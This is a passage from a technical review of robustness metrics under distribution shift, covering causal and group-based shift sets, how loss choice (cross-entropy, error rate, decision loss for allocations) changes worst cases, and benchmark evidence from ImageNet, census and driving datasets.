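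Thams and colleagues warn of the same danger in their own method. If the named shifts leave out an important change, the worst-case loss will be too optimistic and may create false confidence. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, a 2026 paper on training, shows formally that minimizing the worst loss over known groups does not directly control the loss of a group missing from the list. Such training can even do worse than ordinary training.

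The user must also fix the right variables. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older, and doctors test 30 percent of the older patients and 10 percent of the younger ones. Three-quarters of the tested patients are then older, against 44 percent of the untested. If the user lets the testing rate double but forgets to fix age, the search will keep these two proportions, and the share of older patients will rise from 50 to 56 percent, even though more testing doesn't change patients' ages. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a conditional shift corresponds to a real change of policy if the fixed variables include everything relevant to how the mutable variable arises.

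Even an observed change doesn't always reveal its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses customer churn data to compare ways of estimating a model's performance after a shift. Reweighting old cases gave accurate estimates when the customer population had changed, but did much worse than a baseline after a "join failure", a fault that gives the model wrong activity figures while customers behave as before. A transport method beat the baseline on the join failure but did much worse than it when customers' behaviour had really changed. Both methods did badly when several changes happened together.

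Thams and colleagues call the worst subsample and their own method complementary, which seems right because the two give different information. If a general search finds no serious harm, the developer has good reason to be reassured about every shift in a very large set. If it finds serious harm, the developer still has to ask whether the shift could happen. Serious harm found in a short list of believable shifts is more informative because those shifts are plausible, but finding little harm there doesn't rule out harm from shifts that aren't on the list.

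### Causal models as a source of limits

Several recent papers try to keep shift sets general while removing impossible shifts. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) do this for transport sets in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*. They assume that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise, and they let the search change the noise but not the functions.

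Suppose blood pressure is the sum of half a unit for each year of age and a part that age doesn't explain. An ordinary transport search can make every patient 20 years older and leave their blood pressure unchanged. In the causal set, the same ageing raises blood pressure by 10 units unless the search also lowers the unexplained part, which is a second change that counts against the budget. The causal set lies inside two earlier kinds of causal transport set, one that keeps only the causal order of the variables and one that keeps only the graph of which variables affect which. Ehyaei and colleagues object that a search limited only by the graph ignores how strong each effect is, so it may turn a weak influence into a strong one.

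Their own set excludes some real changes, such as a new drug that lowers blood pressure in older patients, because the drug would change the function itself. Thams and colleagues take the opposite approach and search over changes to the mechanism that the user names. A developer therefore has to know whether the functions or the noise will change at the next hospital.

When the shift set is a class of causal models, every candidate can sometimes have the same worst case. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) studies such a set for rules that choose an action for each case. The worst-case distribution doesn't depend on the rule, so a developer can find it before training one. The search finds the most harmful relationships for each action separately, and a different rule only changes how often each action occurs. The proof assumes that the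 training data contain every value of the variables that the actions affect.

Yang and colleagues use the model's prediction as the mutable variable. Their search makes patients more or less common according to the model's prediction for them, while keeping the distribution of the true outcome given the inputs fixed. A model is immune to all such shifts exactly when its squared error, averaged over patients with predictions below a threshold, is the same for every threshold. Checking this requires varying only the threshold, instead of searching over endless reweightings. However, models with different predictions face different sets of shifts, so this check is better suited to examining one model than to ranking several.

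They contrast their approach with anchor regression and DRIG, which learn the directions of plausible shifts from data collected under several conditions. Unlike an input shift, those shifts can affect inputs, outcomes and hidden variables together. On data from experiments that switched off genes or reduced their activity in human cells, a combination of DRIG and their own method had the lowest worst-case error in most settings, which suggests that the two methods protect against different shifts.

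### Groups that change inside

Group-based sets, such as the one Hu and colleagues proposed for the error rate, are an older compromise. They let the proportions of the groups change but keep the distribution of cases within each group fixed. If the proportions can change without limit, the worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) object that this relies too heavily on the recorded members of each group, since a rare group may have few of them and they may represent it badly. In Waterbirds, a common test dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, so there are few pictures for judging how a model handles waterbirds on land.

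Their shift set therefore has two levels. The group proportions may change freely, and each case may also move within its group by up to ε/√n, where n is the number of training cases in the group. Cases in a group of 50 can therefore move ten times as far as cases in a group of 5,000. They also built new tests in which the rare groups differ between training and test data, in some cases just by splitting the data differently. They report that existing robust training methods consistently failed on these tests and that theirs did well.

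The method measures movement in the network's last hidden layer, where distances should reflect an image's content better than pixel differences do. This suits training but complicates comparing models. Two networks represent the same image differently, so the same limit allows different changes to the image in each, even when the user has chosen identical groups.

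## Which loss is being made worse: prediction errors and bad decisions

Two searches with the same model and the same shift set can find different worst cases if they maximize different losses. Losses that score one prediction at a time usually rank cases in the same order. A loss that scores a decision based on many predictions can lead the search to quite different people.

### Losses on single predictions

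Three losses are common for models that predict probabilities. The 0-or-1 loss, whose average is the error rate, is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to a wrong class and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The Brier score is the sum over all classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

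With two classes, such as appendicitis and no appendicitis, cross-entropy, the Brier score and the 0-or-1 loss depend only on p, the probability the model gives to the true class. Cross-entropy is −ln p, the Brier score is 2(1 − p)², and the 0-or-1 loss is 1 when p is below 0.5. None of them rises as p rises, so they rank cases in the same order, apart from ties. A search that can reweight every case separately therefore gives more weight to the same patients under all three.

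The amount of extra weight still depends on the loss. When p falls from 0.4 to 0.01, cross-entropy rises from 0.92 to 4.61 and the Brier score from 0.72 to 1.96, while the 0-or-1 loss stays at 1. Chi-squared weights increase linearly with the loss, so a cross-entropy search concentrates more on a few confident mistakes than a Brier search does. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a single patient with p at one in a million has a loss of 13.8, about as much as 15 patients with p at 0.4 combined.

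With three classes, the order can change. Suppose a child has appendicitis, and the other possible answers are a stomach infection and no illness.

| Appendicitis | Infection | No illness | Cross-entropy | Brier score | 0-or-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0 |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to appendicitis, so the evenly spread forecast is slightly worse. The Brier score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. One wrong class at 0.60 adds more to it than two wrong classes at 0.31 each, so the lopsided forecast is worse by that measure. It is also worse by the error rate, because its most likely class is wrong.

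Cross-entropy and the Brier score can't disagree much about which of two forecasts is worse. With three classes, they can order the forecasts differently only if the total probabilities placed on the wrong classes are within about 13 percent of each other. The error rate can disagree with both scores more when there are many classes. With 62 land-use categories, one forecast can be right while giving the true category a probability of 0.05, and another can be wrong while giving it 0.45.

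Even with two classes, average cross-entropy and error rate can disagree about which group is worse. Suppose a search may change only the sizes of two groups, which are equally large in the original data. In the hesitant group, the model always gives the correct class a probability of 0.6. In the confident group, it gives the correct class 0.99 in 90 percent of cases and 0.45 in the rest. Average cross-entropy is 0.51 in the hesitant group and 0.09 in the confident one, but the error rate is zero in the hesitant group and 10 percent in the confident one. The table shows what happens if either group may grow to 80 percent of the data.

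| Population | Cross-entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, half hesitant | 0.30 | 5% |
| Worst case for cross-entropy, 80% hesitant | 0.43 | 2% |
| Worst case for the error rate, 80% confident | 0.17 | 8% |

Each loss is lower under the other loss's worst-case shift than on the original data. A developer who searched with cross-entropy would report that the most dangerous population is one in which the model makes fewer mistakes than before. The last two rows form a small cross-evaluation matrix, which gives each metric's value under the worst-case shift for every other metric.

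### From predictions to decisions

Hospitals and welfare offices often use predictions to divide something scarce, such as beds or places on a training course. The decision loss is how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one. Ren and colleagues compare the two decisions under the true needs:

$$\mathrm{DL}(Y, \hat Y) = f(Z^*(Y), Y) - f(Z^*(\hat Y), Y)$$

Y is the list of true needs in a cohort (the people who compete for the same resource), Ŷ is the list of predicted needs, Z* is the best allocation for a given list, and f is the benefit of an allocation. The definition also allows a ratio instead of a difference.

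Suppose a ward has one free bed. Four people arrive on Monday and four on Tuesday, and only the first person each day needs the bed.

| Day | Scores | Errors at a 0.5 threshold | Cross-entropy | Who gets the bed | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 75% | 1.74 | The person in need | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.45, 0.55, 0.10, 0.10 | 50% | 0.45 | A healthy person | 1 |

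A search using the error rate or cross-entropy would make days like Monday more common, even though the right person got the bed on Monday. A search using the decision loss would make days like Tuesday more common.

Who gets the bed depends only on who has the highest score. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) describes the general pattern for decisions whose objective is linear in the predicted quantities. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the decision or its loss. A small change in a prediction usually doesn't either, but the loss jumps if the change switches the best decision. Many inaccurate predictions have zero decision loss, as perfect predictions do.

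In one of Liu's examples, a driver chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on the conditions, x. If the driver relies on the line that best fits the recorded costs, they switch routes at x = 4, although the right point is about x = 1. A line that fits the costs much worse gives nearly the right switching point.

Prediction errors do limit the decision loss. Liu shows that the decision loss cannot exceed the size of the prediction error times the size of the change in the decision. For a single bed, the limit is twice the largest error in any predicted need. If every prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, no reweighting of the recorded people can push the decision loss above 0.2. For yes-or-no needs, the limit is useless once the model misclassifies one person, because it then rises above 1, the largest possible loss for a single bed.

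### Why people in a cohort have no losses of their own

A reweighting search normally starts from a list of losses, one per person, but a decision loss provides no such list. Tuesday's false alarm, with a score of 0.55, did harm only because a person in need with a score of 0.45 was competing for the same bed. If that person had stayed at home, the same false alarm would have done no harm.

Suppose that four people arrive each day, independently of one another, and that they are of three kinds. Missed patients need the bed but have a score of 0.45. False alarms are healthy people with a score of 0.70. The rest are healthy people with a score of 0.10. The bed goes to the wrong person whenever a day brings at least one missed patient and at least one false alarm. If their shares are m and a, the probability of this is

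$$1 - (1-m)^4 - (1-a)^4 + (1-m-a)^4$$

The table allows a chi-squared radius of 3, using the (w − 1)² form of the divergence. That radius is just large enough for everyone on the ward to come from a group that made up a quarter of the original arrivals.

| Population | Missed | False alarms | Other healthy | Cross-entropy | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
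| Worst case for cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 0 |
| Worst case for the decision | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The shift that maximizes cross-entropy fills the ward with false alarms, so nobody needs the bed and the decision loss is zero. The worst case for the decision requires both false alarms and missed cases on the same day, and cross-entropy under that shift is still 83 percent of its maximum.

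Ren and colleagues describe a similar emergency room, where some patients have very noisy outcomes but almost never need intensive treatment. The model predicts outcomes better for the other patients, but their needs vary widely. A search with an individual loss selects more of the noisy patients, for whom any allocation is nearly as good as any other.

### A shift set with two levels

Patients don't arrive independently. When one comes in with a respiratory illness, others are more likely to follow on the same day. A shift set that only changes how common each patient is would not capture this dependence, so Ren and colleagues use two levels, cohorts and the patients within them. Each cohort has its own hidden circumstances, such as the amount of disease in the town, and its members arrive independently given those circumstances. The search may change how common each recorded cohort is and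 who arrives within each cohort, with a separate limit on each kind of change.

The hidden circumstances never have to be measured, because the search only reweights recorded cohorts and recorded people. It solves

$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} Q_\xi(j) \sum_{(X,Y)} \Big( \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q_j(x_i, y_i) \Big)\, \mathrm{DL}(Y, m(X))$$

Q_ξ(j) is the new frequency of cohort j, Q_j gives the new probabilities of the people in it, and m is the model. The inner sum runs over every possible draw of n people.

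Once each cohort has a worst-case loss, the outer search over cohorts is an ordinary reweighting problem, which is easy. The inner part, finding each cohort's worst-case loss, is hard because the probabilities multiply one another. The formula for the four-person ward is a polynomial of degree 4, but the experiments used cohorts of 40, and computers cannot in general find the maximum of a polynomial that large in reasonable time.

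Ren and colleagues therefore approximate it. For each cohort, their algorithm

1. draws many sets of people using the current weights,
2. estimates how fast the decision loss would rise if each person became slightly more common,
3. finds the most harmful weights within the limit, as if those rates were constant, and
4. moves a fixed part of the way towards them.

The main experiments used 15 rounds for each cohort, with 35,000 draws in each round. A final reweighting of the cohorts completes the search.

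The justification for the method subtracts 1 from the loss, which never exceeds 1, and describes the weights by their distance from the original ones. The objective then has no positive second derivatives, a kind of diminishing returns called DR-submodularity. Earlier work guarantees at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the best value for such problems.

The guarantee seems weaker than it sounds. Subtracting 1 would have the same effect on any loss with an upper limit, so we learn little about allocation in particular from this property. The earlier guarantee also assumes that any one variable can fall while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for weights that must add up to 1. The experimental check of the algorithm is probably better evidence.

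### The census experiments

Ren and colleagues used US census data to predict whether a person is employed, whether they earn more than $50,000, and how much they earn. In each of these three tasks, an imagined official directs limited help to people who are likely to be unemployed or poor. Each state's residents formed one cohort.

For each state and task, they trained one model with an ordinary loss (cross-entropy or squared error) and another with a loss based on a downstream allocation, for a total of 300 models across 50 states and three tasks. The employment models were logistic regressions, and the income models were small neural networks. Each task used five of the following losses.

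| Loss | What it measures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of people misclassified | The two yes-or-no tasks |
| Cross-entropy | Penalty on the probability of the truth | The two yes-or-no tasks |
| Squared error | Squared error in predicted income | Income in dollars |
| Top-k | Benefit lost when k units go to the highest scores | All |
| Knapsack | The same, but each person's cost rises with years of education | All |
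| Fairness | Inequality between racial groups in the share of needy people who get help | All |
| Utility | Welfare lost when a budget goes to the wrong people | Income in dollars |

They searched for the worst case for every combination of model, state and loss, 75,000 in all. They then drew cohorts from each worst case and calculated the average of every other loss on them. In the cross-evaluation matrices, each row is the loss the search maximized and each column is the loss they evaluated. They divided each entry by the diagonal entry in its column, where the two losses are the same.

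Each loss was generally highest under its own worst-case shift. In one highlighted example, where models were trained with cross-entropy to classify incomes, the shift that was worst for accuracy produced only 14 percent of the worst-case top-k loss. An official who tested the model only for accuracy would have seen a small part of the possible harm. Modest changes to the allocation problem, such as making the cost of helping a person depend on education, could also expose shifts that had not looked like the worst case before.

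Under cross-entropy, the worst case gave people more weight the further their predictions lay on the wrong side of the threshold, as the ordering argument implies. Under squared error, it gave more weight to people with larger gaps between predicted and true income.

The fairness loss produced a very different pattern. In one cohort from the employment task, the search gave the most weight to high-scoring people who were either non-white and unemployed or white and employed. Help then reached most of the non-white people who needed it, while white employed people received help in place of white unemployed people. The search had raised the weight of people the model classified correctly. No reweighting search using the error rate or cross-entropy would do this while it could still add weight to badly predicted people.

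With the utility loss, the worst-case shift added weight to only some of the people whose incomes were badly predicted. It added weight to people with high incomes if the model predicted low ones, because they would wrongly receive money. It added little weight to people whose true and predicted incomes were both high, even when the prediction was far off, because they would not receive money either way.

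### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for disagreement between the metrics is how far the off-diagonal entries fall below 1. The diagonal is high whether or not the metrics disagree, because each loss is by definition highest within a shift set under its own worst case. An entry above 1 would only mean that the search had failed. The 14 percent figure is an example that the researchers picked, so it may not be typical.

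The matrices also have no row for the original data. Suppose the top-k loss in the original data was already 20 percent of its worst-case value. The figure of 14 percent would then mean that the worst case for accuracy made the allocation better. If the original value was 5 percent, the same shift nearly tripled the loss. A more informative number is the share of the possible rise:

$$\frac{\text{loss under the other metric's worst case} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss under its own worst case} - \text{original loss}}$$

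In the example with the hesitant and confident groups, the cross-entropy search finds a shift that lowers the error rate by 3 points, when another shift could have raised it by 3. The search therefore achieves minus 100 percent of the possible rise in the error rate.

Errors in the search are a limited concern. Ren and colleagues compared their algorithm with a general-purpose solver on cohorts of eight people, where the exact polynomial is manageable. For each combination of task, loss and training method, they plotted a curve of how the result improved with more draws. The algorithm exceeded 80 percent of the solver's value in 87 percent of the curves, and 60 percent in all of them. If the top-k search found only 80 percent of the true maximum, the 14 percent would really be 11 percent, and the disagreement would be larger than reported. But the check doesn't cover cohorts of 40, and the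 solver itself can miss the best solution.

The sizes of the shifts are a more serious concern. Ren and colleagues set the two limits to 40 and 6.25, which they describe as a balance between allowing hardly any change and allowing everything. Staib, Wilder and Jegelka (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, developed the routine that the search borrows, and they write the chi-squared limit as

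$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$$

where w_i is the weight of case i. If Ren and colleagues kept this scaling and applied the limit of 40 to 40 people, the radius within a state is 2 in the form (w − 1)². Applied to 50 states, the limit of 6.25 gives a radius of 0.25. The search can then drop a fifth of the states, but within a state it can drop two-thirds of the people.

A radius of 2 restricts the search only loosely. A model that misclassifies 8 of 40 people has a worst-case error rate of 77 percent, which is hard to imagine in any real state. Staib and colleagues show that, with 40 people and a limit of 40, the limit stops restricting the search once 14 or more people tie for the highest loss. If a model misclassifies 20 of the 40, the worst case for accuracy is a cohort in which every prediction is wrong, and many different sets of weights produce one. If 14 of the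 20 are missed people and 6 are false alarms, the worst-case cohort can include both kinds of mistake or only the missed people. The top-k loss can then depend on which of these the algorithm returns.

Whether two losses seem to agree can also depend on the size of the shift. For small chi-squared shifts, the worst shift for one loss achieves a share of the possible rise in the other equal to the correlation between the two losses across people, because the weights are linear in the loss. A decision loss has no value for each person, so the correlation uses the rate at which the loss rises as that person becomes more common. In the ward with one bed, this correlation is 0.95. The next table shows what happens as the radius grows.

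| Chi-squared radius | Decision loss in the worst case for cross-entropy | Highest possible decision loss | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 9% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 | −96% |

At a radius of 0.25, a cross-entropy search finds nearly as much harm as a decision-loss search. At a radius of 2, it finds almost none of the possible harm, because false alarms make up about 85 percent of arrivals and nobody needs the bed on more than half of the days. The census result may therefore depend heavily on the large radius within states, and the metrics might agree much better for the moderate shifts that officials usually expect. Running the same experiment at several radii would show whether they do.

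The mix of error types probably matters too. If nearly all of a model's errors in a state are of one kind, the worst case for accuracy resembles the ward full of false alarms, and any allocation does about equally well. A model that makes both kinds of error equally often would have a much higher entry in the matrix.

A smaller issue is the scale of the losses. To fit the algorithm, Ren and colleagues replaced squared error with its logarithm divided by a constant. If the matrix keeps this scale, different worst cases will look alike in its squared-error entries. Halving a squared error of about a billion (a typical error of $33,000) lowers its base-2 logarithm only from 30 to 29, a drop of about 3 percent.

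All the data came from the US census, and all three tasks concerned work and income. The people in each cohort were drawn at random from the same state and were not really competing for anything, unlike a hospital's patients on a given day. The study also did not test the worst cases against a real shift. It shows that the worst cases can differ greatly, but how much they would differ in a hospital, for example, remains unknown.

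### Costly situations and bad decisions

A search can maximize the cost of a decision instead of the decision loss, and the two can lead to different worst cases. Suppose ten people need the only free bed on one day. Nine go without, however good the model is, so the cost is 9 and the decision loss is 0. On another day, one person needs the bed but a healthy person gets it, so the cost and the decision loss are both 1. Maximizing the cost makes the crowded day more common, while maximizing the decision loss makes the day with the mistake more common.

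Training methods have used both. *3D-Learning* searches for the distribution with the highest expected cost and uses it to set aside computing capacity for language models, where forecasting too low a workload can badly degrade the service but forecasting too high a workload only wastes some money. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization* instead trains on the worst-case decision loss, also called regret, over a Wasserstein set around the data.

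The decision loss seems better for evaluating a model, because a high cost may reflect a shortage that no model could fix. A manager deciding how many beds to buy needs the cost instead, because the purchase is meant to address that shortage.

### Measures of shift that include the decision

The usual measures of shift also don't account for decisions. In the two-route problem, suppose the uncertain route's cost rises from 2 to 7. The Wasserstein distance is 5, but the driver should still take the fixed route, which costs 1. If the uncertain route's cost instead falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the distance is only 0.2, but the best route changes, and the cost for a driver who stays on the fixed route is 0.1 higher than necessary. Liu therefore calls KL divergence and Wasserstein distance "decision blind".

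Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, built a distance between datasets that combines the usual differences in inputs and outcomes with the difference in quality between the datasets' best decisions. In their example, a linear model must pick the single best resource. Two source datasets were equally far from the target when compared only on inputs and outcomes, but a model trained on one had zero decision loss on the target, and a model trained on the other had a loss of about 4. In the first source, as in the target, the best resources are at the top end of the range, so a model trained on it picks the right one.

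They then tested how well the distance predicts the benefit of training a model on one dataset and fine-tuning it on another. Including decisions in the distance improved the predictions considerably on two tasks, picking the best resources and finding efficient paths across video game maps. It added little on an inventory task, because the best order quantity closely followed demand, so a distance based on outcomes already contained most of the information. The strongest results used weights chosen to maximize the same correlation that the researchers reported, which makes the method look better. But on the video game maps, a version with preset weights also did better than the ordinary distance once the target dataset had about 30 examples.

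Liu describes a measure, developed with Suhan Liu, that replaces the distance in a transport measure with the decision loss:

$$W(\mu, \nu) = \inf_{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \gamma}\big[\ell_{\text{decision}}(x, y)\big]$$

Here γ is a way of pairing cases from distribution μ with cases from ν, and the loss is how much worse the outcome is if we act on x when the truth is y. The result is zero when the cases can be paired so that each pair calls for the same decision, even if the paired cases are far apart. Swapping μ and ν can change the result, since acting on μ when the truth is ν may be worse than the reverse.

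A measure based on decision loss suits the question of whether an observed shift matters, but it seems less suitable for limiting the size of shifts in a worst-case search. The limit would already largely determine how much decision loss a shift can cause. The search would also allow arbitrarily large changes that affect no decision, because they would count as zero shift.

*Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) applies the idea to decisions already in use. In one example, a city has two police districts. If demand for the police grows evenly everywhere, the data shift but the old boundary is still the best one, whereas if demand moves to one corner, the boundary should change. The test uses the old boundary to infer how the planners weighed response times against officers' workloads. It then finds a new boundary using half of the recent data and uses the other half to check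 whether the old one is worse by more than a set tolerance. In their experiments, including one on a real police-zoning problem, the test separated harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than methods that ignore the decision.

Zheng and colleagues note that a rising loss does not by itself justify a new decision, because the loss may have risen for every option while the old decision is still the best. A better option can also appear while the loss from the old decision stays the same. Their test needs data from after the shift, so planners can use it to learn when to reconsider a decision, but not to predict a harmful shift.

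## Do the metrics agree on shifts that really happened?

The worst cases described so far came from searches, whereas a benchmark uses a second test set that researchers either collect separately or make by altering the first. A model's score on the second set works as a robustness metric whose shift set contains one distribution. Researchers have scored thousands of models on many such test sets, so they can compare the resulting rankings. They can also check whether any metric predicts the loss under an observed shift, which is a real change between two collected datasets.

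Two benchmark scores may rank models differently because they use different data, summarize the same results differently, or cover shifts of different sizes.

### Scores that remove the effect of accuracy

Accurate models tend to stay comparatively accurate after a shift, so ranking models by accuracy on shifted data mostly repeats the ranking by ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argued that a robustness score should remove this effect. They tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Using 78 models with ordinary training, they fitted a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original data. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

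$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original data and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted data. They also defined relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that uses some robustness method with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In one of their examples, accuracy falls from 80 to 75 percent for one model (J) and from 90 to 76 percent for another (K). Suppose the curve predicts 68 percent for J and 80 percent for K.

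| Score | Model J | Model K | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the shift | 75% | 76% | K |
| Drop in accuracy | 5 points | 14 points | J |
| Effective robustness | +7 points | −4 points | J |

If J was made by applying a robustness method to a standard model that scored 78 percent after the shift, J's relative robustness is −3 points, so the method lowered accuracy on the shifted data.

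Effective and relative robustness also gave opposite results for real models on sets of nearly identical video frames, where the shifted accuracy is the accuracy on the worst frame in each set. On one such dataset, models trained to resist deliberate pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For the ResNet-50 network, their average relative robustness was −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than similarly accurate models usually do, but they were less accurate on the worst frames than the same network with ordinary training.

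A score that measures only the drop in accuracy can favour a model that is worse on both datasets. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) adapted more than 31,000 image models to new tasks and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. On average, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 12.4 percent on the original data and 40.6 percent on the shifted data, while another network, gMLP, had 14.0 and 41.3 percent. ResNet-50 was better on both, yet its error rate rose more (by 28.3 points, against 27.3). The difference between the two rises is about as large as its uncertainty, so it is not a good reason to choose gMLP.

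A recent study of self-driving cars shows how far such scores can diverge. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, compared four models that predict how road users will move. They took about 45,000 recorded driving scenes and split them in three new ways, so that the test scenes had unusually many irrelevant road users, unusual danger or unfamiliar road layouts. For each of five error measures, they divided the error of a reference model by the error of the model under test, on the familiar scenes and on the held-out ones:

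$$r = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m} \sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{seen}}^{\text{ref}}}{m_{\text{seen}}^{\text{model}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{unseen}}^{\text{ref}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}^{\text{model}}}}$$

A score above 1 means the model does better than the reference. For the "quality" score, the reference is a naive model that sees only the car's own past path. For the "stability" score, it is the same model trained and tested on a random split of the scenes. The scores below are averaged over the three splits.

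| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive reference | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Navarro and colleagues call the two rankings close to inverses of each other, and the rank correlation is −0.8. But that is based on only five models, and the naive one contributes a lot to the correlation because it has little accuracy to lose. Without it, the correlation is −0.6 over four models, which could easily be due to chance.

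The stability score also depends on how hard the new scenes are, so a model can look stable because its test became easier. The naive model scores above 1 because the split by road layout gave it easier scenes. Its best guess of the final position was off by 7.7 metres on the held-out roads, which were mostly straight, compared with 10.7 metres on the random split.

### Altered photographs and newly collected ones

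The scores above disagree about the same predictions on the same data. A single score can also give conflicting results when the data changes.

Taori and colleagues compared synthetic shifts, which alter existing photographs, with natural ones, which consist of unmodified images. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and attacks that search for small pixel changes that make the model fail. The main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set that some of the same researchers had built by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Among models not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks.

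These correlations probably understate the real relationship a little. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimals), so effective robustness barely varied between models. Even one of the best models, trained on 11,000 image categories, beat the prediction by just 2.1 points. With so little variation, sampling error hides much of any real relationship. But the researchers reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts, where the predictions were less exact.

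The attack results matter for worst-case metrics in general because an attack searches for the worst case by changing each image within a small limit to raise the loss, much as a transport search does. Attack scores correlated most strongly with the video-frame tests, which also use the worst of many small changes. A worst-case metric may therefore predict an observed shift of the same kind but be useless for a new collection of photographs.

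Accuracy under some single corruptions, such as brightness changes and blur, predicted accuracy on newly collected photographs better than accuracy under the average corruption did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs. A developer could use accuracy under these corruptions to compare existing models, but training a model to improve it might not help on real shifts.

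One of the natural test sets, ImageNet-A, is almost a worst case for ResNet-50, because it contains only labelled web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models with lower ordinary accuracy than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on it. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brought at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A, so newer models quickly caught up and classified many of the images correctly.

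Later work on more datasets supports the main finding. Wenzel and colleagues drew their 172 pairs from 36 image datasets, including photographs, drawings, satellite images and wildlife camera pictures. They fitted a line that predicts accuracy after the shift from accuracy before it, then checked whether any other metric explained the line's errors. Among the metrics computed on the original dataset, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy after the shift. Scores on corrupted images and under attack also predicted it well but added little once ordinary accuracy was known. Accuracy on a shifted dataset other than the one the developer cared about was a better predictor than any of these metrics.

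Wenzel and colleagues also found that ordinary accuracy, measured before a shift, doesn't always predict accuracy after it. On some pairs of datasets, the two rose together. On others, models with nearly equal accuracy before the shift differed widely after it, every model failed, or there was no clear pattern. They never found that higher accuracy before the shift systematically went with lower accuracy after it.

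The other metrics depended even more on the data. Calibration measures how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Its correlation with accuracy after the shift was strongly positive on wildlife-camera pictures and strongly negative on satellite images. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that the best method changed with the dataset and the kind of shift. A ranking from one observed shift is therefore weak evidence about the ranking under another.

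### The same patients, scored for different mistakes

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the group where it does worst. It is also the model's worst-case accuracy when group sizes can change without limit. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other metrics across more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also had higher accuracy on data with equal-sized groups. But they tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest share of correct answers among the cases a model assigns to any one class.

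For example, suppose 1,000 patients form two groups, 100 who are ill and 900 who are healthy. Model L flags 60 of the ill patients and 45 of the healthy ones, while model M flags 90 of the ill and 180 of the healthy.

| Score | Model L | Model M | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 81.0% | L |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60.0% | 80.0% | M |
| Accuracy with equal groups | 77.5% | 85.0% | M |
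| Worst-case precision | 57.1% | 33.3% | L |

Model M misses fewer ill patients because it flags more people, so two-thirds of its alarms are false. No new dataset can settle which model is better, because the scores are based on different mistakes. Yang and colleagues find this conflict especially worrying in medical diagnosis, where a model with high worst-group accuracy may still raise many false alarms.

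They also measured how much worst-group accuracy a developer loses by using the wrong score to choose a model. They assumed that the developer doesn't know the groups and has to decide when to stop training using a score on validation data. The table shows how much lower worst-group accuracy is, on average over six datasets, than if the developer had stopped at the best moment.

| Score used to stop training | Worst-group accuracy lost |
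|---|---|
| Accuracy in the worst class | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy with equal classes | 2.7 points |
| AUROC | 8.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 points |

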